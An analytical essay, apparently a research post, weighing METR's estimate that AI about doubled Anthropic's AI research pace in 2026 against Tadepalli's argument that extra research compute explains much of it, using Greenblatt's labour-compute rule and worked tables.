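### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how all this had affected the pace of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

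METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be about twofold, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

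METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

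Barlark reports that METR also expects no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that forecast too. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

### Whether a new training method explains the acceleration

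In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have just adopted an important method later than OpenAI did. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models did not change in this way until late 2025. If the same method caused both changes, it would explain Anthropic's acceleration without assuming that AI sped up the company's research.

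This fits both METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 and the smaller speed-up it found when it included other developers. The cause of the current pace is less clear. OpenAI's models kept improving at the faster rate after their change, so the same pattern at Anthropic does not show that AI took over as the cause. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be better evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because one new method should bring only one change of pace.

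### The labour needed to double the pace

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra reasons in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If the speed-up comes from software alone, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
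3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She puts the increase needed today at about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of about twelvefold. But self-reports may be far too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI helps even as much as having every employee work four times as fast. He may have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

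### Tadepalli's calculation

Cotra's estimate assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli argued on 28 November that Anthropic had a strong reason to make it grow faster. He uses a rule from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. With the same chips, progress speeds up by K^0.55. But researchers now have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is worth more to the company. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company should keep adding chips until it has K times as many. The total speed-up is then

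K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% for AI and 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% for compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes. The table shows what these shares would mean if software progress became 2.5 times as fast.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Speed-up |
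|---|---|---|
| More productive researchers | 44% | 1.50× |
| Extra research compute | 36% | 1.39× |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.20× |
| Together | 100% | 2.50× |

In this example, AI makes researchers about 2.1 times as productive. Without the extra compute, AI would have to make them 3.8 times as productive to speed up research by the same amount.

"Extra" compute here means compute beyond the old trend. Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so growth at the same rate would not explain why progress sped up. For compute to explain the speedup, the company would have needed about 2.1 times as much research compute as the old trend predicted. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that faster growth in research compute could still be the cause, according to Barlark.

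Public figures do not show whether research compute grew that much. Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year.

### If extra compute costs more or arrives late

Tadepalli concedes that the price of compute probably does not stay the same, because a company that wants more chips must outbid other buyers or take them from its own customers and training runs. If the cost of the next chip rises in proportion to compute^m, the best response to a K-fold gain in labour is

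growth in research compute = K^(0.55 ÷ (0.55 + m))

The next table shows how AI's share changes. The middle column leaves out the 20% due to other causes.

| Rise in the cost of the next chip when research compute doubles | AI's share of what AI and compute did together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
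| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI deserves less than half the credit is therefore fragile, since a cost increase of only 15% per doubling would overturn it. His broader point holds up better. Barlark reports that in his calculation AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. This result appears to refer to the middle column, so it matches METR's estimate only if compute was the only other cause. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the rule assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

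Rental prices rose much less than that in 2026, by 28% in six months for an on-demand B200. Taking chips from customers may have cost Anthropic more than renting, because of lost sales. But this would raise AI's share only if the cost per chip climbed as research took more chips, and nobody outside the company knows how steeply it did.

Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust its research compute. For AI to supply 80% of the joint effect, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment. If labour rose fourfold, for example, research compute would have grown about 1.5-fold beyond its trend instead of fourfold. Tadepalli finds such a slow response implausible a year after the acceleration began, and would be "shocked" if frontier developers did not constantly reconsider how they divide their compute.

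He may be underestimating the delay. Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research as late as February, so the company had only months to respond to much of the gain, and it usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead. It could move chips between teams sooner, and in May it rented a SpaceX cluster that was already running, but it probably adjusted only partly.

### Other exponents

If compute keeps pace with labour, AI's share of the joint effect equals the exponent on labour. AI would account for 72% of the whole acceleration with an exponent of 0.9, and 27% with an exponent of one-third. Tadepalli considers 0.9 implausible because Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. If firms spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the exponent on labour should be below 0.55.

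Budgets are a weaker guide now that AI does some of the work. The chips that run Claude as a research assistant are counted as compute in the accounts, but they supply labour. A labour exponent estimated from the accounts could therefore be too low, though the correction would have to be very large to raise it to 0.9.

### What staff reports imply

Greenblatt's rule also allows a check that does not depend on how Anthropic responded. If labour rose K-fold and software progress became 2.5 times as fast,

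AI's share = 0.55 × ln(K) ÷ ln(2.5)

AI accounts for 42% of the speedup if the gain in labour was twofold, and 83% if it was fourfold. The fourfold gain that employees reported in March would therefore support METR's estimate, with extra compute accounting for little of the speedup. If the true gain was half as large, it would support Tadepalli's estimate. Cotra's third step would lower both shares, because some of the labour only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

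Staff comments in METR's report, as quoted by Barlark, give mixed evidence. One researcher describes being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another is trying many more experiments at once. More experiments usually need more compute, so these comments support Tadepalli. But the researcher quoted in an earlier section is now limited only by ideas and compute. If Anthropic had expanded research compute in step with labour, compute should be no scarcer relative to labour than before. That comment is consistent with compute having grown more slowly than labour, in which case AI accounts for more of the acceleration so far.

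### How METR and Tadepalli could both be right

The two estimates may partly answer different questions. Without better AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra research compute, so one can credit AI with everything that compute achieved, which gives AI the full 80%. One can also ask what better AI would have achieved if research compute had stayed on its old trend. In the example above, software progress would then have sped up 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

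According to Barlark, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute. METR's assessment does not address this point because it appeared three weeks before his post.

The 1.8-fold figure is the relevant one for a government considering a limit on research compute, because it estimates what would happen if AI improved and the supply of chips did not respond. Tadepalli argues that his result strengthens the case for such limits. The choice of figure also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's division of the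 speedup between AI and compute makes that less clear, unless compute bought because of AI counts as part of AI's effect.

### Past causes and future limits

Even if compute caused much of the acceleration, it won't necessarily limit further acceleration soon. If Anthropic sped up partly by adding research compute, and can keep adding it, then Tadepalli's 36% and METR's forecast of no significant bottleneck could both be correct. Alternatively, experiment compute might have stayed on its old trend, contributed nothing to the acceleration, and become the main obstacle to further speed-up.

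*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that extra labour has already sped up research twofold without running into a compute bottleneck. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though compute could still become a limit later. But if research compute grew along with labour, as Tadepalli believes, the speed-up is poor evidence of what labour can do alone.

Even if research compute stayed on its old trend, the acceleration so far would not rule out a fairly low ceiling. In the previous section's example with an elasticity of 0.71, ten times the labour raises research output 2.4-fold on fixed compute, close to the speed-up in software progress that Cotra infers. With an elasticity of 1, output rises 3.2-fold. A further tenfold increase in labour would separate the two cases more clearly, multiplying output by another 1.6 in the first and 3.2 in the second.

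Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of 1, so it cannot reveal a ceiling on progress, but it does show how much a future chip shortage could slow progress. If AI made researchers another ten times as productive, progress would become ten times as fast with ten times the research compute, but only 3.5 times as fast with none added. METR's forecast covers only twelve months, and Epoch AI notes that within a few years the leading developers may no longer be able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows.
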